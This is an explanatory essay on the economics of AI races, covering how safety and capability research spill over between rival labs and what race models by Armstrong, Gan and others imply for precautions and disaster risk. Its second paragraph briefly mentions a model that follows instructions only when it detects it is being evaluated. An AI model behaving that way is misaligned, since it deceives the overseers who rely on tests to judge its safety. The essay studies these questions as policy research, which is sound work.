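# Sharing Safety Research While Guarding Capabilities in an AI Race

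## What does it mean for safety and capability knowledge to spread at different rates?

Companies and governments competing to build advanced AI produce two kinds of research. One makes AI systems more powerful or quicker to build, and the other makes systems at a given level of power less likely to cause a disaster. Rivals learn both kinds by reading papers, hiring each other's staff, imitating products or stealing files, but they may learn one kind faster than the other. Economists use the word *spillover* for the part of one developer's research that a rival can use without paying for it. The size of each spillover affects how much developers spend on safety and how much danger they accept to win.

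Suppose a lab discovers a training method that produces an equally good model at two thirds of the cost. It also devises a test that exposes a dangerous behaviour older tests miss, such as a model following its instructions only when it detects that it is being evaluated. If the lab publishes the training method, competitors can train their next models for less and the lab's lead shrinks. If it publishes the test, competitors can find the same fault in their own models, which also protects the lab if the disaster it fears would affect everyone. But competitors who get the test for free may hire fewer people to write their own. The usual advice, the *publish-and-secure policy*, is to publish the test and keep the training method secret.

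### The two rates

*Capability knowledge* is know-how that makes systems more powerful or quicker to build. *Safety knowledge* is know-how that lowers the chance that a system of given capability causes a disaster. This definition holds capability fixed because a developer can always reduce danger by building a weaker system, which takes no safety knowledge. Some results belong to both kinds, and whether anyone can reliably tell the two apart is a separate question.

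The *safety spillover rate*, written σ (sigma), is the share of a rival's safety research that a developer can use, from 0 to 1. The *capability spillover rate*, κ (kappa), is the same share for capability research. If a developer does an amount x of safety research and its rival does an amount y, the developer's *effective safety*, meaning all the safety knowledge it can apply, is

x + σy.

With x = 10, y = 6 and σ = 0.5, effective safety is 13. It would be 10 if nothing spilled over and 16 if everything did. Capability adds up the same way, with κ in place of σ.

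A developer only partly controls these rates. If it publishes a test that runs only on its own internal tools, σ will barely change. A training recipe it keeps secret can still leak when an engineer changes employer. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, counted the movement of staff and interns among the important ways that ideas spread between AI companies, alongside conference papers and released code. "Spillover" also has a second meaning in this literature. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses it for safety work that advances capability, rather than for a leak to a rival.

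Safety and capability knowledge can each spread quickly or slowly, which gives four regimes. AI research in 2016 came close to having both kinds of knowledge open. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, according to Bostrom. Nuclear physics was similar before the war. American, German and Soviet scientists published major findings on fission in open journals until the Americans began to conceal theirs around 1940 (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*).

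Anthropic's publication of Constitutional AI is an example of the regime in which only safety knowledge is open. In December 2022 it published the method, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles, but it kept the weights of its Claude models (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) private.

Few developers would choose to share only their capability knowledge, but theft or carelessness can have the same effect. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without the staff who know how it fails. In a partly similar case, scientists put the gene sequences of Ebola and influenza on the internet. A sequence helps a reader make the virus but includes no information on how to keep it inside a laboratory.

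The Soviet biological weapons programme kept both safety and capability knowledge secret. It worked in "closed cities" that most maps left out, and outsiders could not learn from its successes or from its accidents, such as an anthrax release from one of its laboratories that killed people in the city of Sverdlovsk.

### Public goods and free-riding

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, uses the standard definition of a *public good* as something *non-rival* (one person's use leaves as much for others) and *non-excludable* (nobody can be kept from using it). Knowledge is always non-rival, but secrecy can make it excludable. A safety test that a lab keeps to itself is a private advantage. The lab could share it at almost no cost, and publishing it would make it a public good.

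Whoever pays to make a safety test may struggle to profit from it. *Appropriability* is the degree to which the originator of an idea can keep its value. Bostrom, following the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 work, noted that a firm with no market power keeps little, though it may still profit if the idea makes something it owns more valuable. For example, a mining company with a new extraction technique earns money from its own ore even if other mines copy the technique. Makers of safety tests have few such assets. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats a good test of frontier AI as a public good, since regulators, customers and other researchers all benefit while the maker receives a fraction of the value. The problem worsens as AI improves, it adds, because the makers must keep writing harder questions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that spillovers and large upfront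 costs probably also lead to too little safety research that explores new ideas.

*Free-riding* is spending less because a rival's spending already helps you. In the arithmetic above, a developer that wants effective safety of 13 must do 13 units of research when nothing spills over, but only 10 when half of its rival's 6 units do. Whether this does harm depends on whether the total falls. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models several firms that build on one provider's AI system and are all protected by the provider's safety spending. Each firm tops up the provider's contribution to a target level, so when the provider spends more, the firm spends less and the combined level does not drop. This result is reassuring about suppliers and customers, but it is weaker evidence about rivals, who gain from beating each other.

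Industrial economists studied this tension before AI developers faced it. Michael Spence (1984), in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance*, pointed out that spillovers weaken each firm's reason to do research but reduce what the industry must spend to achieve a given improvement. Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, modelled two competing firms in which each firm's research cuts its own unit cost and cuts its rival's by a fraction β of that amount. When the firms choose their research separately, each does less as β rises. At β = 1 each does half as much as at β = 0 but ends up with the same unit cost, because it benefits fully from both firms' research. Unit costs are lowest at β = ½. These results do not transfer directly to AI safety, since a cheaper rival hurts a firm and a safer rival may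 protect it, but spillovers have the same two opposing effects.

### The race between speed and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the basic model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That team's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

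Each team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is *enmity*, a measure of how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, at which a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/µ. Against this, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that event it now runs an extra risk of ε, a loss of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

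s = µ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.

With µ = 1, two teams and full enmity, s and the chance of disaster are both one half. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With two teams and enmity of one half, the formula gives full precautions and no disaster. Two fully hostile teams each have an expected payoff of one quarter, but would each have one half if both took every precaution.

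People in a laboratory version of a race behave somewhat as the theory suggests. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that a player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour influenced unsafe choices. These findings came from exploratory analysis, and because the risk fell on the individual player, the experiment provides little evidence about a disaster that everyone shares.

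Each side in a race can free-ride on the other's precautions when the loser's count as well as the winner's, as they would if both sides test dangerous systems along the way. In the two-state race of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with capabilities unknown, full enmity and both sides' precautions counting equally, each state takes half the precaution it would if only the winner's mattered (unless it would then have taken every precaution). Each precaution slows the state just as much as before but gives half the protection. A spillover of safety knowledge protects a racer without slowing it, an effect this set-up leaves out. The racer may keep that protection or use it up by taking more risk, which is known as *risk compensation*.

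### Knowing how and knowing how far

Both σ and κ measure the spread of know-how, but rivals can also learn how far along a developer is. In 1957 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The boast was a bluff and contained no engineering that Americans could use. American planners already believed that they were behind, and the United States built intercontinental missiles in a hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that when the United States discovered the truth in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviets had 4.

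When an AI lab publishes its score on a difficult benchmark, rivals learn about its progress, but κ does not change. The same may happen unintentionally when a lab publishes a safety test that it demonstrated on an unreleased model.

The models disagree about whether this second kind of information is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that it usually is. For two teams with full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster when nobody knows any capabilities, 33% when each team knows its own, and about 42% when everyone knows everything. The 42% figure comes from close races. If the leader is ahead by a gap Δ and takes precautions s, the follower can win only by taking precautions below s − Δ. The follower stops trying when winning that way is worth no more to it than letting the leader win. The break-even point is s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so the leader can take precautions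 of at most Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to compete. With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 therefore means a 70% chance of disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge once luck plays a large enough part, because a state that learns it is far ahead or far behind competes less.

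Fudenberg and Koh (2026) favour disclosure more strongly in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms continuously adjust their speed while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm passes it. If firms can hide internal progress for a time, one that breaks an informal truce gets a longer head start before the other reacts, so truces are harder to keep. Much of the disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues probably comes from timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and can never respond to each other, so the only effect of information is to help a team judge when cutting corners would benefit it.

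### Protective technology first

The idea behind publish-and-secure is older than the current AI industry. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom argued that people can rarely stop a profitable technology permanently but can influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed *differential technological development*, a strategy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, vaccines and diagnostics should come before new biological weapons. He restated the idea as a general principle in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, divides protective technologies into those that make a dangerous technology safer, those that defend against it, and those that replace it with something that does the same job at less risk.

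The principle concerns what exists and when, whereas σ and κ concern who can use it. A lab that doubled its safety research and showed it to nobody would follow the principle, but σ would be zero. Krakovna (2016) addressed the question of access directly in *Clopen AI*, asking which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. Bostrom judged openness about safety measures plausibly good for both present and future generations. He worried that openness about source code and science could tighten the competition just as advanced AI arrives, leaving the winner no time for any precaution that causes delay.

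In a recent model, by contrast, sharing every capability finding slows the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs racing through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gains from arriving early and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. With three labs and illustrative numbers, the race takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time, a figure that Gan takes from another group's scenario and does not offer as an estimate. A common limit on research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If every lab instead published every capability finding immediately (κ = 1), no lab could get ahead, so none would have a prize to hurry for, and the labs would slow to the same pace without an imposed limit.

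Bostrom and Gan make different assumptions about whether any lab can still win the race after publication. Bostrom considered openness that brings rivals closer together while being first still matters, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a narrow lead makes the leader careless. Gan's result requires publication so complete that no lab can be first. Gan concedes that the result fails if labs delay release, keep some research private, or face a foreign rival that reads their work without publishing its own. Real labs face all three conditions.

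## How do the two spillovers change what equal rivals spend on safety?

Real labs share some of their safety and capability research, and a smaller model than Gan's can show how these partial spillovers affect spending. The model below is an illustration built from standard parts. Its split of resources between safety and performance, its rule for who wins and its zero payoff for the loser resemble those in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), which studies how the price of computing power affects safety. Nobody has fitted the model below to data, so its percentages show the direction of an effect and are not estimates of real risk.

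### Two labs with one unit each

Two equal labs each have one unit of resources. A lab puts s of it into safety research and the remaining 1 − s into capability research. Writing s′ for the rival's safety spending, the lab's effective safety and effective capability are

S = s + σs′

C = (1 − s) + κ(1 − s′).

The lab wins the race with probability C² / (C² + C′²), where C is its effective capability and C′ is its rival's. The square makes a lead more decisive. A lab with twice its rival's effective capability wins 80% of the time, compared with 67% without the square.

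The winner avoids disaster with probability S/2, which reaches 1 only if both labs spend everything on safety and share all their safety research. Losing and disaster are both worth 0, so each lab's payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by S/2.

Suppose both labs spend s, and one of them moves a tiny amount ε from capability to safety. Its effective safety rises by ε. Since S is (1 + σ)s, the proportional gain is εA/s, where

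A = 1/(1 + σ).

The move also costs the lab some of its chance of winning. Its own effective capability falls by ε, but the rival's falls by κε, because the rival was using that research too. Relative to the rival's, the lab's capability falls by a proportion (1 − κ)ε/C. When the labs start level, a 1% fall in relative capability cuts the chance of winning by 1%, from 50% to 49.5%. Since C is (1 + κ)(1 − s), the proportional loss is εB/(1 − s), where

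B = (1 − κ)/(1 + κ).

The lab has no reason to move in either direction when the gain equals the loss, so A/s = B/(1 − s). Solving for s gives

s = A/(A + B), and so S = (1 + σ)s = 1/(A + B).

A measures each lab's incentive to invest in safety, and B measures its incentive to race. With no spillovers, both equal 1, and each lab spends half its resources on safety.

| Safety spillover σ | Capability spillover κ | Own safety spending s | Effective safety S | Winner avoids disaster | Effective capability C |
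|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 0 | ½ | 3/4 | 3/4 | 37.5% | 0.375 |
| 1 | ½ | 3/5 | 6/5 | 60% | 0.6 |

### Safety spillovers crowd out spending but still help

When all safety research spills over and capability research stays secret, each lab cuts its safety spending from a half to a third. Economists call this *crowding out*, where one party's contribution displaces another's. Effective safety still rises from 0.5 to 0.67. It would have risen to 1 if the labs had kept spending a half, so free-riding eliminates two thirds of the possible gain.

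Crowding out is weaker when labs already spend a lot on safety. For a small increase in σ, labs lose a fraction 1 − s of the gain. Labs that spend half their resources on safety lose half the gain, and labs that spend three quarters lose a quarter. They never lose all of it, because a higher σ always lowers A and therefore raises S.

The labs put the resources they save into capability, so C rises from 0.5 to 0.67 along with S. The ratio S/C is 1/(1 − κ) whatever σ is. If a system twice as powerful needed twice as much safety research, sharing safety research would therefore make the labs' systems no safer.

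Jensen and colleagues allow for a weaker version of this problem with a parameter θ, which sets how much safety a lab loses as its system's performance rises. With θ = ½, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster in the two-lab model becomes S/(2√C). Labs respond to the extra danger by spending more on safety. Sharing all safety research still raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 58% to 71%. That is a relative gain of only 22%, although S rises by 50%, because the extra capability undoes part of the gain.

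The benefit of sharing also depends on how decisive the race is. Full safety spillovers raise S from 0.67 to 1 without the square in the contest formula, but only from 0.33 to 0.4 with a fourth power in its place. Labs in a more decisive race spend less on safety, so each has less research for the other to use.

This analysis concerns safety work that customers do not reward. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, and that this investment is hard to separate from improvements in product quality. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. A lab that shares this kind of research helps its rivals sell their products as well as prevent accidents. The crowding out in the table applies better to catastrophic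 risks. The insurance paper cites reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities as evidence that firms neglect these risks.

### Capability spillovers weaken the reason to race

If half of all capability research spills over and no safety research does, a lab that spends more on capability also speeds up its rival, so it gains less of a lead. Each lab raises its safety spending from a half to three quarters, and the chance that the winner avoids disaster rises from 25% to 37.5%. Effective capability falls from 0.5 to 0.375, even though each lab can use half of the other's work. Keeping capability research secret can therefore lower safety when the labs are equal.

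The two spillovers also strengthen each other. Full safety sharing raises the winner's chance of avoiding disaster by about 8 percentage points when capability research is secret, and by 22.5 points when half of it spills over. Capability spillover gives labs less reason to race, so they spend more on safety and have more safety research to share. They also cut their safety spending less sharply when they can use a rival's safety research.

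Both labs would gain from a deal to share. Each lab's payoff is half the winner's chance of avoiding disaster, which is 12.5% with no spillovers and 30% in the last row of the table. But neither lab gains by sharing alone. If one lab publishes half of its capability research, its own payoff falls from 12.5% to about 11%, while the overall chance of avoiding disaster rises from 25% to about 32%. If it instead publishes all of its safety research, its payoff falls to about 9% and the overall chance rises to about 33%. The rival spends less on safety and more on winning. In this model, a lab that cared only about its own victory would keep both kinds of research secret, even though publishing either would make disaster less likely.

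### When a rival's safe victory is worth something

That last result depends on full enmity (e = 1). If enmity is lower, the loser receives 1 − e times the winner's chance of avoiding disaster, as in the race of Armstrong and colleagues. The same steps as before give s = A/(A + B) again, but now

A = [1 + (1 − e)σ]/(1 + σ)

B = e(1 − κ)/(1 + κ).

A has an extra term because a lab now also benefits when its safety research protects a rival that wins. B shrinks in proportion to e because a lab gives up less when it loses. When e = 1, the formulas reduce to the earlier ones.

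At e = ½ and κ = 0, full safety sharing raises effective safety from 0.67 to 1.2 and the winner's chance of avoiding disaster from 33% to 60%. Each lab's own safety spending falls by only a tenth, from 0.67 to 0.6, compared with a third under full enmity. A lab that values its rival's success half as much as its own has more reason to keep funding research the rival will use.

Labs may be able to lower their effective enmity by agreement. Bova and colleagues study a *windfall clause*, under which developers promise to donate a share τ of any enormous profits. If firms regard the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, pledging half the profits multiplies enmity by 0.625, for example lowering it from e = 0.8 to e = 0.5. In the two-lab model with secret capability research, that reduction raises the winner's chance of avoiding disaster from 28% to 33% if the labs share no safety research, and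 from 43% to 60% if they share all of it. These gains assume that the winner keeps its promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

### If the loser can cause a disaster too

The table covers the case where only the winner can cause a disaster, which Jensen and colleagues treat as their alternative case. In their main case, every developer has an independent chance of causing a disaster, and any disaster ruins everyone's payoff. The main case seems to fit better for accidents during testing, or if several labs deploy powerful systems.

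Crowding out disappears under this assumption. The chance of avoiding disaster is now S/2 × S′/2, so a lab's safety research benefits it by making its own system safer and, to the extent that the research spills over, its rival's. A rise in σ makes the first benefit proportionally smaller, since the lab can already rely on its rival's work, but makes the second larger by the same amount, so A equals 1 whatever σ is. With capability research secret, each lab spends half its resources on safety whether or not the other can use the results. Full sharing therefore doubles effective safety from 0.5 to 1 and raises the chance that neither lab causes a disaster from about 6% to 25%.

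Emery-Xu and colleagues instead average the two sides' precautions, so a weak effort by one side does less damage than when the probabilities multiply. If the two-lab model averages them the same way, safety spending falls to a third but again stays the same at every σ. The labs free-ride on each other even without sharing, and sharing does not increase the free-riding.

### A fixed safety threshold

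The most pessimistic result about sharing assumes instead that a system is certain to cause a disaster if its effective safety is below 0.5, and that research beyond 0.5 brings no further benefit. Only the winner's system matters, as in the table. Each lab then spends exactly enough to reach the threshold, because spending more would slow it down without reducing the risk of disaster.

With no spillovers, each lab spends 0.5 on safety. With full safety spillovers, each spends 0.25, and their combined spending keeps effective safety at the threshold of 0.5. If capability research stays secret, effective capability rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the labs use the whole benefit of sharing to go faster. The firms in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which top up a supplier's contribution to a target level, free-ride in the same way.

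The labs may also disagree over who should spend more on safety. With full sharing, any two amounts that add up to 0.5 are an equilibrium, including 0.1 from one lab and 0.4 from the other. With that split, the lab that spends 0.1 wins 69% of the time. Each lab therefore has a reason to wait for the other to do the work, and to publish late.

A threshold of this kind is plausible for some problems. Once a lab has a reliable way to protect its model weights from theft, it may gain little from a second one. A threshold is less plausible for the danger that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, because labs do not know how much safety research would be enough. A lab that is unsure where the threshold lies gains something from each extra unit of research, which brings the model back towards the gradual case in the table.

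In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises at a rate g, where 1 is a firm's maximum development speed. Cooperating firms advance at exactly g, which the paper calls *pacing*, and run no risk. Nobody in the model pays for safety research, so nobody can free-ride on it. If shared research raised g from 0.5 to 0.6, pacing firms would develop 20% faster but be no safer, because their risk was already zero.

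Faster safety progress can also lead racing firms to start pacing, which cannot happen with the one-shot threshold. In the simplest version, a constant risk of disaster λ applies whenever the leading firm is beyond the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Firms that start level on the threshold cannot sustain pacing if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β). Racing at full speed is not an equilibrium if λ is above (1 − g)α. Between the two values, firms may either pace or race.

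With α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.4, the two values at g = 0.5 are 0.5 and 1, so only constant racing is an equilibrium. At g = 0.7 they are 0.3 and 0.6, so pacing and constant racing are both equilibria. At g = 0.85 they are 0.15 and 0.3, so only pacing is. Faster safety progress encourages restraint because a firm that waits for safety gives up less growth.

The effect has a limit. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the risk grows in proportion to the distance beyond the threshold, and does so slowly enough, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1. Even when both firms would prefer to pace, neither can bring that about by slowing down alone, because a rival that expects a race will keep going.

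### More than two labs

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race with the same choice between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), while safety lowers the risk of what they call "doom" but delays arrival. In their abstract, they attribute the risk to technical factors, market structure, resource constraints and institutions, and don't mention either kind of spillover. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, each firm decides once and for all, as in the two-lab model.

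Its main result is that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the pool towards speed and raises the risk. The two-lab model behaves the same way with more labs. If four labs divide the two units that two labs had, and nothing spills over, total safety spending falls from 1 unit to 0.8. With full safety spillovers it falls from 0.67 to 0.29, because each lab now has three others to free-ride on. Sharing still raises the effective safety of each of the four labs from 0.2 to 0.29, but this does not make up for the split.

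Gan finds a similar pattern when each added lab brings its own computing power. In that calibration, two labs put 11% of their compute into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In a summary from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it takes part in the race, so the firm may as well try to win. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they reduce the risk of doom in markets below the critical size and increase it in markets above. A spillover gives each firm more to work with, so its effects in their model may be similarly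 mixed.

According to the Harris School's summary of the paper, a firm that can credibly promise to spend more on safety should induce its competitors to slow down. This result probably depends on spillovers as well. In the two-lab model without spillovers, if one lab commits to raising its safety spending from 0.5 to 0.67, the other's best reply is to go from 0.5 to about 0.57. With full safety spillovers, if one lab raises its spending by the same amount, from 0.33 to 0.5, the other goes only from 0.33 to about 0.36. The rival still has less reason to hurry, but it can also use the first lab's extra safety research instead of doing its own. A lab would therefore have more influence on its rival's safety spending if it kept its safety research secret, although the rival would be less safe.

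### What the two-lab model leaves out

The model breaks down when all capability research spills over. At κ = 1, B is 0 and each lab spends everything on safety. Neither lab can get ahead by spending on capability, so neither builds the system they were racing to build. This happens because, in the model, an earlier or more powerful system is valuable only as a way to beat the other lab.

Labs in Gan's model still have some reason to hurry, because they discount later payoffs by 0.25% a month. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if it lowers *cumulative hazard*, the monthly danger of catastrophe added up over the whole period, by about 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 comes from discounting, 0.005 from each lab counting only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and 0.075 from the contest for the lead. When every lab publishes every finding immediately, only the 0.0025 remains,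 and capability research falls from 50% of compute to 0.06%. That share is so small partly because Gan leaves out the money that labs earn from customers in the meantime. With that revenue included, labs that shared everything would probably do much more capability research.

The number of labs in the table is also fixed, but published capability research can bring in new developers. Suppose that every developer can cause a disaster, that half of capability research and all safety research spills over, and that each of the two labs therefore avoids disaster 75% of the time. The chance that both avoid it is 56%. If a third developer used the published work but avoided disaster only 40% of the time, the chance that all three avoid it would be 22.5%, even if the first two did not react. That is below the 25% that two labs would achieve by sharing safety research and keeping capability research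 secret. The model also leaves out people who would deliberately misuse a powerful system. More safety spending by the labs does little to stop someone who has used their published research to build a system for causing harm.

When the labs are equal, neither has a lead to protect, and capability spillovers make both more careful because they shrink the advantage either could gain by cutting safety. If one lab is already ahead, the same spillovers also help the follower catch up, and the leader may respond by cutting its precautions.

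## Does guarding capabilities help when one racer is ahead?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, when capabilities are public, the leader's level of precaution is its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the lead therefore doubles the leader's precautions, unless they reach that maximum.

Suppose that each team can use a share κ of the other's capability. Both gain, but the follower gains more because it has more to copy, and the lead falls from Δ to (1 − κ)Δ. The leader's precautions become

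s = (1 − κ)Δ/e.

If two teams are fully hostile and one leads by 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40% when no capabilities spill over to the rival and 70% when half do. Averaged over randomly drawn leads, with µ = 2, the same increase in spillover raises the risk from 42% to 67%. If all capabilities spill over (κ = 1), the teams are tied and the winner takes no precautions.

A leader with a long lead over a less hostile rival can leak some capabilities without cutting precautions. With enmity e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.8, it takes full precautions and could lose 0.3 of its lead before it had to cut any. After that, each 0.1 of lead lost reduces precautions by 0.2, compared with 0.1 under full enmity. Lower enmity can also make up for a leak. The windfall pledge from Bova and colleagues that multiplies enmity by 0.625 would restore the precautions a leader loses when a leak erases 37.5% of its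 lead.

This is the opposite of the result for two equal labs because different things leak. Armstrong and colleagues give each team its capability at the start, and here only that capability leaks. The time a team saves by skipping precautions does not, so cutting corners helps as much as before while the lead shrinks. In the two-lab model, extra spending on capability also helped the rival, which made racing less worthwhile. If the speed gained from cutting corners leaked in the same proportion as everything else, κ (below 1) would drop out of the formula above, because the team with the higher score would still be ahead. Real cases are probably mixed. Rivals cannot copy the month a lab saves by skipping tests, but they can learn from the model it releases early.

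### A follower that learns from the leader

Armstrong and colleagues treat the race as a single decision. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint, follows a leading country and a following one month by month through the same takeoff period as in Gan's earlier model. The follower's progress each month is

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The second term is *diffusion*, the spread of methods from the leader to the follower. The rate δ plays a similar role to κ, but measures how quickly knowledge leaks rather than what share leaks. In the baseline, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month.

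Because diffusion depends on the gap, it fades as the follower catches up. A leader that stops advancing therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch a halted leader is

ln(1 + u)/δ,

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. Suppose the follower is six months behind and diffusion supplies four fifths of its progress, so u = 4. It catches up in about 12 months, because its speed falls towards a fifth of what it was. If all diffusion stopped on the day the leader halted, the follower would have to cover the whole gap at that lower speed, which would take 30 months.

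In Gan's full model, research speeds up as AI systems improve. In the baseline, the follower starts six months behind, would take 12 months to catch up if the leader halted, and initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. Nobody has measured that share. Gan inferred it from the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, which come from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. The result is sensitive to the lag. In the constant-speed version, with the same catch-up time, a four-month lag implies a share of 94% and an eight-month lag implies 58%.

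The baseline also implies a weak follower, whose own research equals what the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power. A country only six months behind probably has more research capacity than that. In a variant where the follower does more of its own research and diffusion supplies 41% of its initial progress, it catches a halted leader in 7.6 months instead of 12. The leader would then have less time to pause and gain less from guarding its methods.

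### What the extra time is worth

In Gan's model, a pause lowers the risk because safety knowledge accumulates while capability stays the same. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. If both countries race at full speed, the chance that either causes a catastrophe is 80%. If the leader stops capability research for 12 months and puts the freed computing power into safety, the chance falls to 29%, with 19 points from the leader's systems and 10 from the follower's.

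The leader can pause for at most 12 months without letting the follower overtake it. Halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months and the longest pause to 15.2 months. If the leader still pauses for 12 months, the risk falls from 29% to 25%, presumably because the follower reaches dangerous capability levels later. If it pauses for the full 15.2 months, the risk falls to 18%. Most of the benefit of better security therefore depends on the leader pausing longer.

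A leader could easily pause without doing dedicated safety research. Gan also simulates a 12-month pause in which the leader does none and uses its computing power to serve customers. The risk is then 71%, and the leader also loses its lead.

A leader with a guarded lead would also do better to use it to slow down early. A monthly cap on risk slows the leader most when its systems are most capable. If one ignores the follower, the cap lowers the risk from the leader's own systems from 75% to 65%. With the follower racing, the same cap raises the combined risk from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down near the end of the takeoff period and the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage.

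Gan compares security with measures that slow the follower's own work, such as chip restrictions. If the follower's own research speed is cut by a quarter, it catches up in 13.5 months, and the risk falls to 28% with the same pause or 24% with the longest one. This does not show that security works better than chip restrictions, because Gan compares halving one quantity with cutting another by only a quarter and leaves out the cost of each.

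The figures also depend on how fast AI develops. If takeoff at full speed lasted 36 months instead of the baseline 18, the best pause the leader could take alone would leave a 49% risk, up from 29%.

### If the leader's safety knowledge reaches the follower

All the figures so far assume that the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff period, for example because it uses its AI to protect everyone from the other country's AI. Gan calls this a substantive assumption, not a result of the model. If the follower also completes the takeoff period, the 12-month pause leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe instead of 29%. The leader has made its own systems safer, but the follower builds equally powerful ones with much less safety knowledge. In the baseline, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's full-speed rate.

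Gan therefore tests what happens if the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. The table shows the chance of catastrophe when both countries finish. In the gradual slowdown in the last row, the leader uses 7.7% of its computing power for capability research and 25% for safety research throughout, compared with 50% and 5% at full speed.

| Leader's policy | Follower learns at half the leader's rate | Follower learns at the leader's full-speed rate | Follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
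|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Longest pause, with safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Gradual slowdown | 90% | 51% | 35% |

Safety spillovers do little to reduce risk in a full-speed race, because the leader has little safety knowledge to pass on and its own systems are already very dangerous. When the leader slows down, spillovers cut the risk by at least half. A follower that receives half of a careful leader's safety research does better than one that matches the leader's ordinary effort.

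The results favour guarding capabilities and sharing safety, but Gan did not simulate the two together. The figures for halved diffusion also use the more optimistic assumption about when the danger ends. Sharing has no downside in this simulation because the follower continues its own safety research whatever it receives, so it cannot free-ride as the equal labs did in the two-lab model. It also does not take more risks when it is shut out.

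### A hostile follower may gamble

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study a follower that does react. In their model, which they describe as preliminary, two states compete to be the first to use a powerful new technology, and a disaster caused by either harms both. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, it has some chance of moving up a level and chooses whether to deploy the technology or wait.

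A state can deploy any version up to its level. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race, but a state has a poor understanding of the most powerful version it can build, so deploying it is more likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 2 can deploy the level 1 version, which it understands better by then. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can win without risk. An attempt may also fail harmlessly, in which case the race goes on. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if a rival wins safely, and −1 if there is a disaster.

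A state that is behind can still take a chance and win, unlike in the race that Armstrong and colleagues model. The follower's attempts are the most dangerous because it understands the technology least.

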